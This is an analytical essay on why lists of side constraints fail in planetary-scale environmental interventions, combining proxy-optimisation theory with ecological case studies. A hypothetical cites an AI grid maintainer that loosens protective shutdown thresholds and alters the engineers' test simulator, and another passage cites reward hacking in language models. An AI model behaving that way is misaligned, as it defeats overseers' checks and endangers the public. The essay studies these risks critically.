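# Why lists of side constraints fail in planetary-scale environmental interventions

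## What does it mean to govern an intervention by a list of side constraints?

To govern an intervention by a list of side constraints is to state its goal, list the harms it must not cause, and accept any plan that meets the goal and avoids those harms. People have run pest control and open-ocean experiments in roughly this way, and they discuss cooling the climate similarly. The method fails when a plan causes a harm that nobody listed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). In his story, somebody asks a machine to fix ocean acidification, the fall in seawater's pH as it takes up carbon dioxide. The machine finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

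The natural fix is to add oxygen to the instructions. Russell then supposes that the reaction also poisons the fish, so fish are added to the list. Then someone remembers the seaweed, "and on and on and on". He told an earlier version of the story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

Russell overstates the effect of losing a quarter of the oxygen when he says it would kill us over several hours. People at sea level would still get about as much oxygen in each breath as people now get at 2,400 metres, which is lower than Bogotá. But people who already live high up would be in serious danger, and probably many other species would be too, so the harm would still be enormous and the point about the list still holds.

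A more serious complaint is that a machine clever enough to find such a reaction would not be stupid enough to run it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued along these lines. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that the machine may know it is causing people problems, but that this knowledge changes nothing if its goals leave out what people value. That seems right for a system that optimises a fixed objective. It is less clear how far it applies to current AI systems, which learn from human text and don't obviously optimise any one written objective. A ministry or a company with a narrow mandate can also ignore harms it knows about, and most of the evidence about large environmental interventions comes from human institutions.

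### Goals, constraints and lists

An intervention's goal is the result it exists to produce, such as less of a weed or a cooler planet. A side constraint is a limit it must respect while pursuing that goal. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person's rights limit what others may do and are not one more good to add up and trade off. Lecture notes from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff who may not violate an innocent person's rights, even if doing so would produce more good overall. Similarly, if a project treats a limit on fish deaths as a side constraint, storing extra carbon doesn't justify exceeding it.

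Nozick's constraints apply to acts, and the sheriff can usually tell what he is doing. Environmental constraints, however, mostly apply to outcomes, so knowing in advance whether a plan respects them requires a forecast. Judging by outcomes is also dangerous when an AI system does the planning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any outcome-based objective leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe.

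An enumerated list is a set of side constraints that somebody writes out item by item before the intervention starts. In symbols, the planner picks the action *a* that makes G(*a*) as large as possible, subject to

c₁(*a*) ≤ L₁, c₂(*a*) ≤ L₂, …, cₘ(*a*) ≤ Lₘ.

Here G measures the goal, each c measures one listed harm, and each L is the most of that harm the planner will accept. An unlisted effect is a consequence that people care about but the list doesn't cover, so it doesn't appear in the formula. If two plans both stay within the limits, the planner therefore chooses the one with the higher G, even if it does far more unlisted damage.

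Russell suspects that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will do worse than neglect the others. In a 2014 statement quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), he says it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Formal models of incomplete objectives give conditions under which this happens.

### Three kinds of intervention

Classical biological control is the release of a pest's natural enemy from abroad, so that it establishes permanently and suppresses the pest. The pest is usually an insect or a weed that arrived in a new country without the enemies that kept its numbers low at home. In this field, the list of side constraints is often a list of species. Before a release, researchers expose the candidate agent to a chosen set of other plants or animals to see which of them it attacks, a procedure called host-specificity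 testing. For weeds, lists chosen by a good rule have mostly worked, and this is the best evidence that list-making can succeed.

Ocean interventions mostly aim at carbon. The oceanographer Jaime Palter (2024) describes marine carbon dioxide removal as techniques for reducing the carbon dioxide in the oceans so that the water can absorb more from the air. The World Resources Institute (WRI), in *Toward Responsible and Informed Ocean-Based Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2022), covers several of them, including alkalinity enhancement (making seawater more alkaline), electrochemical treatment of seawater, and artificial downwelling, which pushes surface water into the deep. An older idea, ocean iron fertilisation, is to add iron to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. Part of the appeal of using the ocean is its capacity. By WRI's figures, 90 percent of the excess heat and 30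 percent of the excess carbon dioxide have already gone into it.

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, means reflecting more sunlight back into space. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) describes it as a way to mask future warming without addressing the greenhouse gas emissions behind it, and points to many gaps in the science. According to the University of Exeter, the two most studied methods are stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which places reflective particles, usually sulphate, in the upper atmosphere, and marine cloud brightening, which makes low clouds over the ocean more reflective. Scientists understand the mechanism of SAI better and think it would be easier to scale up. Nobody has yet done either on a scale that would change the global climate, so the evidence comes from models, volcanic eruptions and small experiments.

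### Missing, misjudged or ignored

Suppose the oceans have recovered and a quarter of the oxygen is gone. If nobody had put oxygen on the list, the loss was an unlisted effect. If oxygen was on the list but the planners' model predicted a loss of a tenth of a percent, the mistake was in the forecast. (Russell's "several hours" is a mild error of this sort.) If the model predicted a loss of a quarter and somebody ran the reaction anyway, neither the list nor the forecast was wrong.

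To prevent a repeat, people need to know which of these happened. A better ocean model can correct a bad forecast but won't stop an official from ignoring good ones, and adding items to the list helps with neither problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that investigators of AI accidents should trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction among them, rather than automatically blame the objective.

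*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug without breaking the mug or any other object. The designer might write a rule to keep some distance from other objects, with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. This finite rule stands in for an open-ended requirement not to break "any other object". An omission from a list of side constraints is likewise a gap between the ideal and design specifications. A bad forecast can occur without such a gap, since people can write down exactly what they want and still be wrong about what their plan will do. Rudner and Toner add that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause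 harm, for instance because its designer is indifferent to the damage.

Deciding whether an effect was listed is harder in real cases, because almost any disaster seems to fall under some item afterwards. "No significant harm to marine life" covers a wide range of effects but doesn't specify what to measure. A reasonable rule is to count an effect as listed only if, before the intervention began, the list had an item covering it that was specific enough to check. This rule is a bit unfair to broad duties of care, which can give a worried official grounds to investigate something unusual. But without it, the claim that lists leave things out would be untestable.

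### Why an effect goes missing

At least five things can keep an effect off the list, and one effect may be missing for several of them at once.

Sometimes a list omits something because nobody valued it when the list was written. An entomologist protecting crops a century ago had little reason to include a native moth. People also don't fully know their own preferences. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell points out that he has no idea whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he can't say how he ranks a future in which he eats it every day. It seems unlikely that people could give a complete account of their preferences about oceans either.

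In other cases people value something but nobody tests for it. Planetary Technologies, a company that works on adding magnesium hydroxide to the sea, supports its safety case with standard toxicity tests, which expose fathead minnows and water fleas to an acute dose. The company reports no toxicity even at concentrations much higher than its projects would use. These results are real evidence, but both animals live chiefly in fresh water, and a short exposure can't reveal a slow effect on, say, sea urchin larvae. Better limits may be coming. *Biological thresholds for marine carbon dioxide removal (mCDR)* (McElhany, Cape and colleagues, 2026) addresses the effects of changes in carbonate chemistry, the part of seawater chemistry that these methods alter on purpose.

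Some effects arise only through interactions, even though each part would pass a test on its own. The number of possible tests quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty species make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even at a single temperature. Even a carefully made list can miss the combined effects of its own items. The 2009 planetary boundaries framework names nine Earth-system processes that human activity should not push too far, among them climate change, ocean acidification and biodiversity loss. It does not list the loss of dissolved oxygen from seas, lakes and rivers, which comes largely from processes it does list. Warmer water holds less oxygen, and nutrient pollution feeds blooms of algae whose decay uses up more. A review led by scientists at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography describes widespread interactions between this oxygen loss and the nine listed processes. However,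 the framework tracks the total pressure of human activity, and nobody designed it as a set of constraints on one project.

An effect can also fall outside the area or period assessed. Every assessment has limits, and whoever sets them decides what gets left out, often without meaning to. A country that wanted to cool itself might look mainly at its own weather, but the University of Exeter's summary warns of potentially large regional climate impacts if countries do not coordinate. An assessment can also end too soon. Writing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner worry less about errors that show up in testing than about slow ones that become visible only after years, or only once a system is running at large scale.

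The last reason is that people respond to the intervention. If solar geoengineering masked the warming, governments might cut emissions more slowly, and no measurement of the stratosphere would reveal that in advance. Whether they would is a political question, which aerosol modellers may feel is not theirs to answer. Russell gives an example from social media. Companies built algorithms to maximise clicks, and an industry of clickbait and disinformation then grew up to feed them, which a reviewer who studied only the algorithms would have missed.

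### What planetary scale adds

Small interventions have these gaps too. A household thermostat has a very incomplete objective but does no harm, because it can affect so little. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) allows a fixed objective where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. A list of side constraints has to cover everything relevant that the intervention can affect, and a planetary intervention can affect nearly everything.

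Scale also makes it harder to repair a list in the ordinary way, which is to try something, notice the harm, add an item and try again. Russell mentions that medicines were once unregulated, that bad ones killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people, and that building a system of regulation took about a century. This was a terrible way to learn, but it was possible because there were many drugs and many patients, and doctors could compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't.

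Scientists have no untreated copy of Earth to use as a control. If rainfall fails somewhere after a decade of aerosol injection, they have to compare the failure with what would have happened otherwise, and for that they depend heavily on simulations. A simulation contains only the processes that somebody put into it, so an effect that is missing from the list because nobody thought of it is quite likely to be missing from the comparison as well. Volcanic eruptions help because they also put sulphate into the stratosphere, but each is a short pulse, so scientists can learn little from it about fifty years of continuous injection.

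Delay makes this worse. When a harm takes twenty years to appear, the operators have had that long to expand the programme, and other people have had that long to build their plans around it. By then the harm will also have other possible causes, and some people will have reasons to blame those instead.

Some changes also spread or persist. An insect that establishes in a new country breeds and disperses on its own, and people can rarely remove it. According to the Scripps summary, oxygen loss in water could have consequences that are irreversible on human timescales. SAI is an awkward case, because the particles fall out within a year or two and the direct cooling fades soon after the injections stop. But if greenhouse gases had kept building up in the meantime, much of the masked warming would arrive within a decade or so. The operators could stop at any time, but by then stopping might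 be more dangerous than continuing. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell and a co-author, who trace the risk from advanced AI to much the same combination, "unpredictability and potential irreversibility". Either would be easier to manage alone, because people can correct a surprise that is reversible and plan for a permanent change that they foresee.

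## Why does optimisation push harm into whatever the list omits?

Protecting something nearly always takes resources. An optimiser that gets no credit for the protection can therefore do better on its goal by using those resources elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had AI systems in mind, but the optimiser in their model need not be a machine, and the model fits an agency with a narrow mandate about equally well.

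### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Overall value, U(s), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, which is written as C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of the resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

People can't write down all L attributes, so they give the optimiser a proxy objective that covers only J of them. The proxy increases with each attribute it covers and doesn't depend on the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call unmentioned attributes. The optimiser then changes the world gradually, staying within the limits, to make the proxy as high as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

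Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimiser settles in some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If the optimiser has settled at s* and some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor, then lowering k by a small amount ε frees some of the budget without changing the proxy, which ignores k. The optimiser can then raise a covered attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ, where eₖ means one unit of attribute k and nothing else. It is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so s* wasn't the maximum.

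The same swap works if people add side constraints. An attribute that appears in neither the goal nor the list still ends at its floor, and an attribute on the list ends at its limit. If oxygen is at 8 and the list requires at least 5, the optimiser will lower it to 5.

### A bay with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. The same model can describe an imaginary bay where people value carbon storage, fish catch, dissolved oxygen and seabed life. Each attribute has a score of at least 0, and overall value is the sum of the scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the higher a score already is, the more of that limit each further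 point uses. All four scores start at 5, so their squares already add up to 100.

| | Carbon | Catch | Oxygen | Seabed life | Proxy (carbon + catch) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximise carbon + catch | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| The same, with oxygen kept at 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |

An optimiser that maximises carbon plus catch raises its score from 10 to 14.1, while the value of the bay falls from 20 to 14.1. If somebody notices the dead water and adds a side constraint on oxygen, this helps quite a lot, raising the bay's value to 17.2, but seabed life is still at zero.

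These numbers make the optimiser look especially bad because four 5s are the best state the budget allows, so any change from there lowers the bay's value. If all four attributes start at 4 instead, the bay is worth 16 and some of the budget is unused. The optimiser can then raise carbon and catch to 5.83 each without reducing oxygen or seabed life, which increases the value to 19.7. After that, it can only raise them further by giving up oxygen and seabed life, and the value falls to 14.1. Anyone who reviewed the project halfway through would probably have called it a success and recommended expanding it.

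If all four attributes start at 3, the value rises from 12 to 14.1, so the bay has improved by the stated measure even though two attributes have fallen to zero.

### How bad can it get?

So Theorem 1 alone doesn't prove that optimising a proxy does net harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of states that the budget allows and that are worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. When this holds for every u, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring value down to any given level, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

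Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if returns diminish towards zero, meaning that each further unit of budget spent on an attribute adds less and less value.

The proviso about floors matters a great deal. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, where value is their sum and the budget requires 2^happiness + 2^beauty to be at most 20. An optimiser that maximises only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lowers beauty to its floor of 0. If the floor is −10 instead, happiness rises to 4.32, but total value drops to about −5.7. The optimiser gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because its objective gives beauty no weight.

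Neth objects that real floors may not be low. In his example, a world that starts with 2 of each is worth 4 and ends up worth 4.25, because the floor prevents a net loss. He also thinks the compactness condition is too strict because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. Optimising a proxy can go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. Under the weaker one, Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor, so optimising the proxy can't reach any of them. Under the stronger one, Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this means an optimiser that settles will leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

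Actual Balance is probably the easiest of these conditions to apply to a planetary intervention, because people can often check it without writing down a value function. For example, no recovery of the oceans would make up for an atmosphere without oxygen. But the condition is stricter than necessary. In the bay where all four variables start at 4, a state with no seabed life and 5.77 of everything else is worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet the optimiser still ends at 14.1, below the starting value.

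None of these results shows how soon a proxy will start to do damage. It could happen from the first day, or after the proxy has served people well for fifty years.

Some evidence suggests that the rise and fall also happens outside toy models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews cases where a language model's proxy score keeps improving while its actual quality stalls and then gets worse. It covers a study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who found that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably with optimisation. The pattern appears under several training methods, and also when people only select among a model's outputs by score. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, although scoring a chatbot's answers is very different from managing an ocean.

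### Complete lists with the wrong weights

Even a complete list may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy takes the world to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling, but some of those states may be terrible. The paper's main result for these proxies is that one of them can drive value down to a given level exactly when the frontier contains a state that bad.

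In the bay, the frontier includes the state with 10 for carbon and 0 for everything else. That state is worth 10, less than the 14.1 that came from ignoring two attributes altogether. Even if the objective includes all four attributes but counts carbon ten times as heavily as each of the others, the total is only 12.8, with carbon at 9.85 and the others at just under 1 each.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that anybody is likely to write one. The result also supports side constraints. A rule that catch, oxygen and seabed life must each stay at 5 protects the bay however badly someone has misjudged the weights, but only if all three are on the list.

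An objective can also fail because it rewards a step towards the goal as if the step were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a world of three states. Suppose the first is an ordinary state worth 0, which takes about a hundred steps to leave. The second is an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and the third is a goal worth 100, from which the system returns to the first. Going round this loop earns about 1 per step. If the objective mistakenly gives the intermediate state a score of 5, a twentieth of the value of the goal, the optimiser stays there forever, because it scores 5 per step instead of about 1. People then get −1 per step, the worst average possible. An ocean programme that earned credit for plankton blooms, which matter only as a means of storing carbon, might go wrong in a similar way.

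### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the optimiser hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. If people also set the proxy to match true value with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. In the bay that starts with four 4s, the optimiser would stop at 19.7. But it would have to hold fixed a large number of attributes that nobody has named. Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world in general, are an attempt to avoid this problem.

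The other remedy is to move slowly and revise the objective often. This can't work if the optimiser might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, because the safest policy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only in exchange for something the proxy covers. People should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most value per extra unit of budget. Close enough to the current state, an increase in this proxy guarantees an increase in value, so people must review the objective before the optimiser moves outside that range.

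In the bay, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its score, so the scarcest attributes should go into the objective first. Instead, people usually include whatever they can measure cheaply.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. But this result needs the assumptions of both remedies. Neth points out that to calculate sensitivities, people must measure every attribute and true value, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest rule of optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This only requires people to know whether value is going up or down.

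Even that is hard to do for an ocean or a climate. Neth mentions that effects may arrive late and that something else may have caused the decline, and both problems are worse at planetary scale.

People can also limit how hard anyone optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy to some moderate level does better than acting with no information, however little people convey about what they want. This theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, doesn't identify the right level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the point where a proxy fails before reaching it. For an environmental programme, the obvious equivalent is a cap on size.

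A more recent proposal is to test whether good behaviour extends beyond the list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat the requirements in an objective as a sample from a larger population of requirements. Designers train a system on some requirements and test it on others not used in training. By one of their theorems, a system that violates more than 5 percent of the population by a clear margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing 120 independently drawn tests. An environmental agency could apply the idea by withholding some of its criteria from project designers.

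The guarantee covers only the population that the tests are drawn from. That population excludes any harm that nobody has thought of and that nobody's method of generating tests would produce. The 5 percent allowance is also a concern, because the theorem counts all requirements equally, so the oxygen requirement could be among the failures.

### Harm from optimisation and harm from ignorance

The argument so far depends on trade-offs between attributes, which the model assumes by making C rise with every attribute. Often the things people value go together. Fish need oxygen, so an optimiser set to produce a large catch from a real bay could not let the oxygen fall to zero. Planners can also choose only their actions, and each action changes many attributes at once. A solar geoengineering programme might control only how much aerosol it releases at a few latitudes. Neither it nor a simulated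 climate controller with the same few settings could trade one country's rainfall for another's at will. These limits are only partly reassuring, since a planner with so few controls may also be unable to avoid a harm it wants to avoid.

On the other hand, trade-offs are more common than they look. In Russell's story, the reaction uses oxygen to fix the acidity, which is a clear trade-off. Poisoning the fish gains nothing in itself, but a catalyst that spared them would probably be slower or more expensive, or at least take longer to find, and a planner who gives the fish no weight has no reason to look for it.

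The argument also depends on strong optimisation, because incomplete instructions are normal and mostly harmless. *Law Informs Code* observes that the parties to a contract can't foresee every contingency, and that contract law handles this partly through general standards that people can apply to new situations. It presumably also helps that most parties don't exploit every gap in a contract as fully as they can.

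*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that, under the conditions it assumes, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. One of its examples is an AI system that maintains a power grid's software. A system acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable system with the objective of reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that engineers use to test the result.

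Ecosystems don't fit this picture well, because a living thing can multiply the effects of a clumsy decision. In 1935, officials in Queensland released cane toads to control beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. The officials didn't know what the toads would do. Nobody had searched very hard for the best possible plan, and there was no real trade-off, since losing the predators produced no extra sugar.

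Harm from ignorance and harm from optimisation can look the same afterwards, because in both cases something people valued was missing from the list and was harmed. But better knowledge has opposite effects on them. A good ecological forecast might well have stopped the release of the toads, because they brought so little benefit. An optimiser that is exploiting a gap in its objective can use a better forecast to find more ways to exploit it. Capping the size of a project makes sense when an optimiser does more damage the harder it optimises. A cap would have done little about the toads, which descend from about a hundred imported animals.

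Many decisions probably involve both optimisation and ignorance. An agency that compares fifty proposals and picks the one with the highest score is optimising, even if everyone involved is cautious and no computer makes the choice. If it also understands the ecosystem poorly, some of the proposals will score well only because nobody thought to count the species they harm.

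## Why are effects that pass through a food web hard to list in advance?

A direct effect is what one species does to another by eating it, infecting it or competing with it. An indirect effect passes from one species to another through a third. If foxes eat rabbits, the loss of rabbits is a direct effect, and the longer grass that results is an indirect one. Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999) point out in *Community interaction webs and zooplankton responses to planktivory manipulations* that a species' response to any disturbance combines both kinds.

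To list the direct effects of removing foxes, people only need to find out what foxes eat, what eats them and what competes with them. There are far more indirect effects. In a web of ten species that all affect one another, there are 109,601 routes from a given species to another that don't visit any species twice, and only one of them is direct. Real food webs have far fewer links than this for their size, but they usually have many more than ten species.

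Even a complete list of routes wouldn't be enough to predict the effect on a species. Some routes help it and others harm it, so the result depends on their total.

### How to add up the routes

Ecologists call a lasting change to a community a press perturbation. To predict its result, they write down a matrix J with a row and a column for each species. Each entry is the effect that one more unit of the column species has on the growth of the row species, measured close to the populations' present equilibrium. If p is the direct push that the change gives to each species' growth, the populations eventually shift by

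Δn = −J⁻¹p.

Here J⁻¹ is the inverse of J. Inverting the matrix adds up all the routes, including those that loop back on themselves.

Suppose a predator eats two prey species, A and B, which compete with each other. One unit of predator lowers A's growth by 0.3 and B's by 0.9. One unit of either prey lowers its own species' growth by 1 and its competitor's by c. If people remove one unit of predator and keep it out, each prey population changes until crowding cancels the relief from predation:

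ΔA + cΔB = 0.3

cΔA + ΔB = 0.9

The solution is ΔA = (0.3 − 0.9c)/(1 − c²) and ΔB = (0.9 − 0.3c)/(1 − c²).

| Strength of competition, c | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.125 | +0.875 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

Suppose a predator eats both species A and A's competitor, but reduces the competitor's growth three times as much as A's. If the two species compete strongly, removing the predator can leave fewer A, because A loses more to its competitor than it gains from no longer being eaten. Someone working from a list of what the predator eats would expect both species to benefit from its removal.

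The formula for A can also be written as 0.3 − 0.9c + 0.3c² − 0.9c³ and so on. The first term is the direct relief from predation, and the second is the harm from having more B. The third is the benefit A gets because its own direct relief holds B back a little. Each later term comes from a longer chain of effects.

### How accurate do the measurements have to be?

If an ecologist estimates c at 0.3, give or take 0.1, A might gain 0.125 or lose 0.07. The forecast for B is much safer, because B gains about 0.9 in either case. If each predation strength could also be wrong by 20 percent, the value of c at which A's response changes sign could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.5.

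In *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments* (1988), the ecologist Peter Yodzis studied how serious this is for larger webs. He took the structures of published food webs, assigned random but plausible interaction strengths, and simulated press perturbations. At realistic levels of measurement error, he often couldn't tell whether a species would increase or decrease, or which species would respond most.

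Later work has reduced this uncertainty somewhat. Mark Novak and colleagues, in *Predicting Community Responses to Perturbations in the Face of Imperfect Knowledge and Network Complexity* (2011), found that predictions for a web with only about 25 pairwise interactions need very accurate measurements of interaction strengths, but that even poor estimates gave better predictions, on average, than knowing only who helps or harms whom. Attayde and Hansson, in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (2001), recommend working out the values an interaction strength could take and how likely each is. An average can be very misleading. If removing fish increases the algae in half of a set of ponds and reduces them in the other half, the mean change may be zero even though every pond has changed.

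Often nobody has measured the strengths of the interactions between species. Modellers can instead specify just the signs of the interactions, draw the strengths at random many times, and count how often each species goes up or down. If a species declines in 95 runs out of 100, the forecast doesn't depend much on the unknown strengths. Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, use a probabilistic method of this general type because information on species interactions is scarce.

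Like any simulation, these methods miss variables that nobody included. Taylor, in *The hidden complexity of simple models*, argues that theorists should worry about omitted variables when they have dynamics of their own. A matrix can also include the right species but leave out an important interaction, such as the effect predators have on prey by frightening them rather than killing them. According to *Bugs scaring bugs* (Culshaw-Maurer, Sih and Rosenheim, 2020), experiments have found that the effects of fear vary widely but are on average about as large as those of killing.

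The main example is a group of South American flies that lay eggs in fire ants. In their native range the flies parasitise only about 0.24 percent of worker ants, so early researchers dismissed them as a means of control. But a single fly can stop hundreds of workers from foraging, and other ants then take the food. This persuaded scientists to release the flies in the United States, where it is still unclear whether they will control the fire ants. Because researchers already knew about this indirect effect, they could test for it before the release by checking whether the flies would harass other ant species as well as whether they would parasitise them.

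### Gall flies, deer mice and hantavirus

Spotted knapweed is a European plant that has invaded dry grassland across western North America. In the early 1970s, scientists released two species of European gall fly whose larvae live in its flower heads and reduce the number of seeds it produces. Some biological control agents attack native species directly, but these flies had kept to knapweeds for over 30 years, so by the usual standard they were a safe choice.

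However, the flies didn't control the knapweed, which kept spreading, and they became extremely abundant along with it. Their larvae spend the winter in the seed heads, where deer mice eat them. In places with a lot of knapweed, the larvae make up 85 percent of the mice's diet in winter, when food is normally scarce. Deer mice are the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a lung disease in people. The disease kills 37 percent of those who develop it.

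Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, compared areas of high and low knapweed density at eight sites in western Montana. They trapped mice every spring from 2001 to 2003 and tested their blood for hantavirus antibodies. In most years the high-knapweed areas had more than 200 larvae per half square metre, compared with fewer than 25 in the low-knapweed areas. In 2002 and 2003 the high-knapweed areas also had about twice as many mice and over three times as many that tested positive.

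A drought in 2000 helped test whether the mice were attracted by the larvae or by the knapweed itself. The drought cut the number of larvae by about 70 percent, but knapweed covered about as much ground in the following years as before. In spring 2001, areas heavily infested with knapweed had no more mice than other areas.

This is good evidence that the larvae increased the number of mice, but the evidence about the virus is weaker. The difference in the number of mice that tested positive was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049), and the difference in the proportion was not (P = 0.065). Pearson and Callaway also didn't measure human infections. Montana's rate of the disease per person, the second highest in the United States, doesn't show that the flies caused any cases.

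An assessor in 1970 could have foreseen part of this. Host-specificity tests show what an agent eats, and the assessor could also have asked what would eat the agent if it became very common. It's not surprising that mice eat a large supply of grubs in winter. But nobody could have listed the increase in hantavirus, because doctors didn't identify the disease until 1993. An assessor who had thought about the mice might still have monitored them.

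*Release of genetically engineered insects* (David, Kaser and colleagues, 2013) suggests going through an insect's possible roles in a food web, such as food, consumer, competitor and carrier of disease, both while its numbers are changing and after they settle. This can uncover effects that a list of vulnerable species would miss. But it only identifies possible effects, so assessors still have to find out how likely and how large they are, and which routes through the food web are strongest.

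Pearson and Callaway suggest a simpler precaution, which is to give as much weight to whether an agent will work as to what it attacks. An agent that suppresses its host also reduces its own food supply, so it becomes less common and has less effect on everything else. Following this rule doesn't require tracing the routes that effects take through the food web.

Knowing about one route also helps people look for similar ones. *Potential Role of Masting by Introduced Bamboos* (Smith, Gomulkiewicz and Mack, 2015) applies this approach to Asian bamboos becoming established in the Pacific Northwest. In many of these species, all the plants over a huge area flower and seed at once, then die. In Asia and South America, such events have set off rodent outbreaks. In the study, captive deer mice ate bamboo seeds as readily as native seeds and bred successfully on them. In the paper's model, a mass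 seeding caused mouse numbers to surge and then crash, after which hungry mice might move into houses and spread hantavirus. No recent mass seeding of these bamboos in the United States has tested this forecast, but it is an example of people tracing an indirect effect before the harm occurs.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

People had introduced cats, rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, halfway between Australia and Antarctica. The cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and managers had removed them all by 2001. The rabbits then multiplied and ate much of the vegetation. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributes the damage to the removal of the cats and puts the cost of further conservation work at over AU$24 million. The study's lead scientist estimated that nearly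 40 percent of the island's area had changed by 2007 (*While the cat's away*, innovations report).

*Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, by Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, disputes the original analysis of the cause. Managers had also been controlling the rabbits with Myxoma virus, which they had released almost every year since 1978. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the laboratory made its last batch in October 2000, which expired in April 2002. The original analysis missed this decline because it treated the virus as either present or absent. The rabbits also had plenty to eat, because the vegetation had been recovering for two decades.

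Dowding and colleagues doubted that the cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Between 1956 and 1978, 50,000 to 150,000 rabbits lived on the island alongside the cats. The original study estimated that the cats could eat up to 13,700 rabbits a year, but 2,000 adult female rabbits could produce almost 40,000 young in that time.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* with a new analysis that used the number of rabbits shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. They attributed an increase of about 20,000 or 40,000 rabbits to the removal of the cats, depending on the population estimate. The virus had a small effect with one estimate and no significant effect with the other. They added that cats might have done little to control rabbits in earlier decades because they had many seabirds to eat. By 1997, rabbits were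 the cats' main food.

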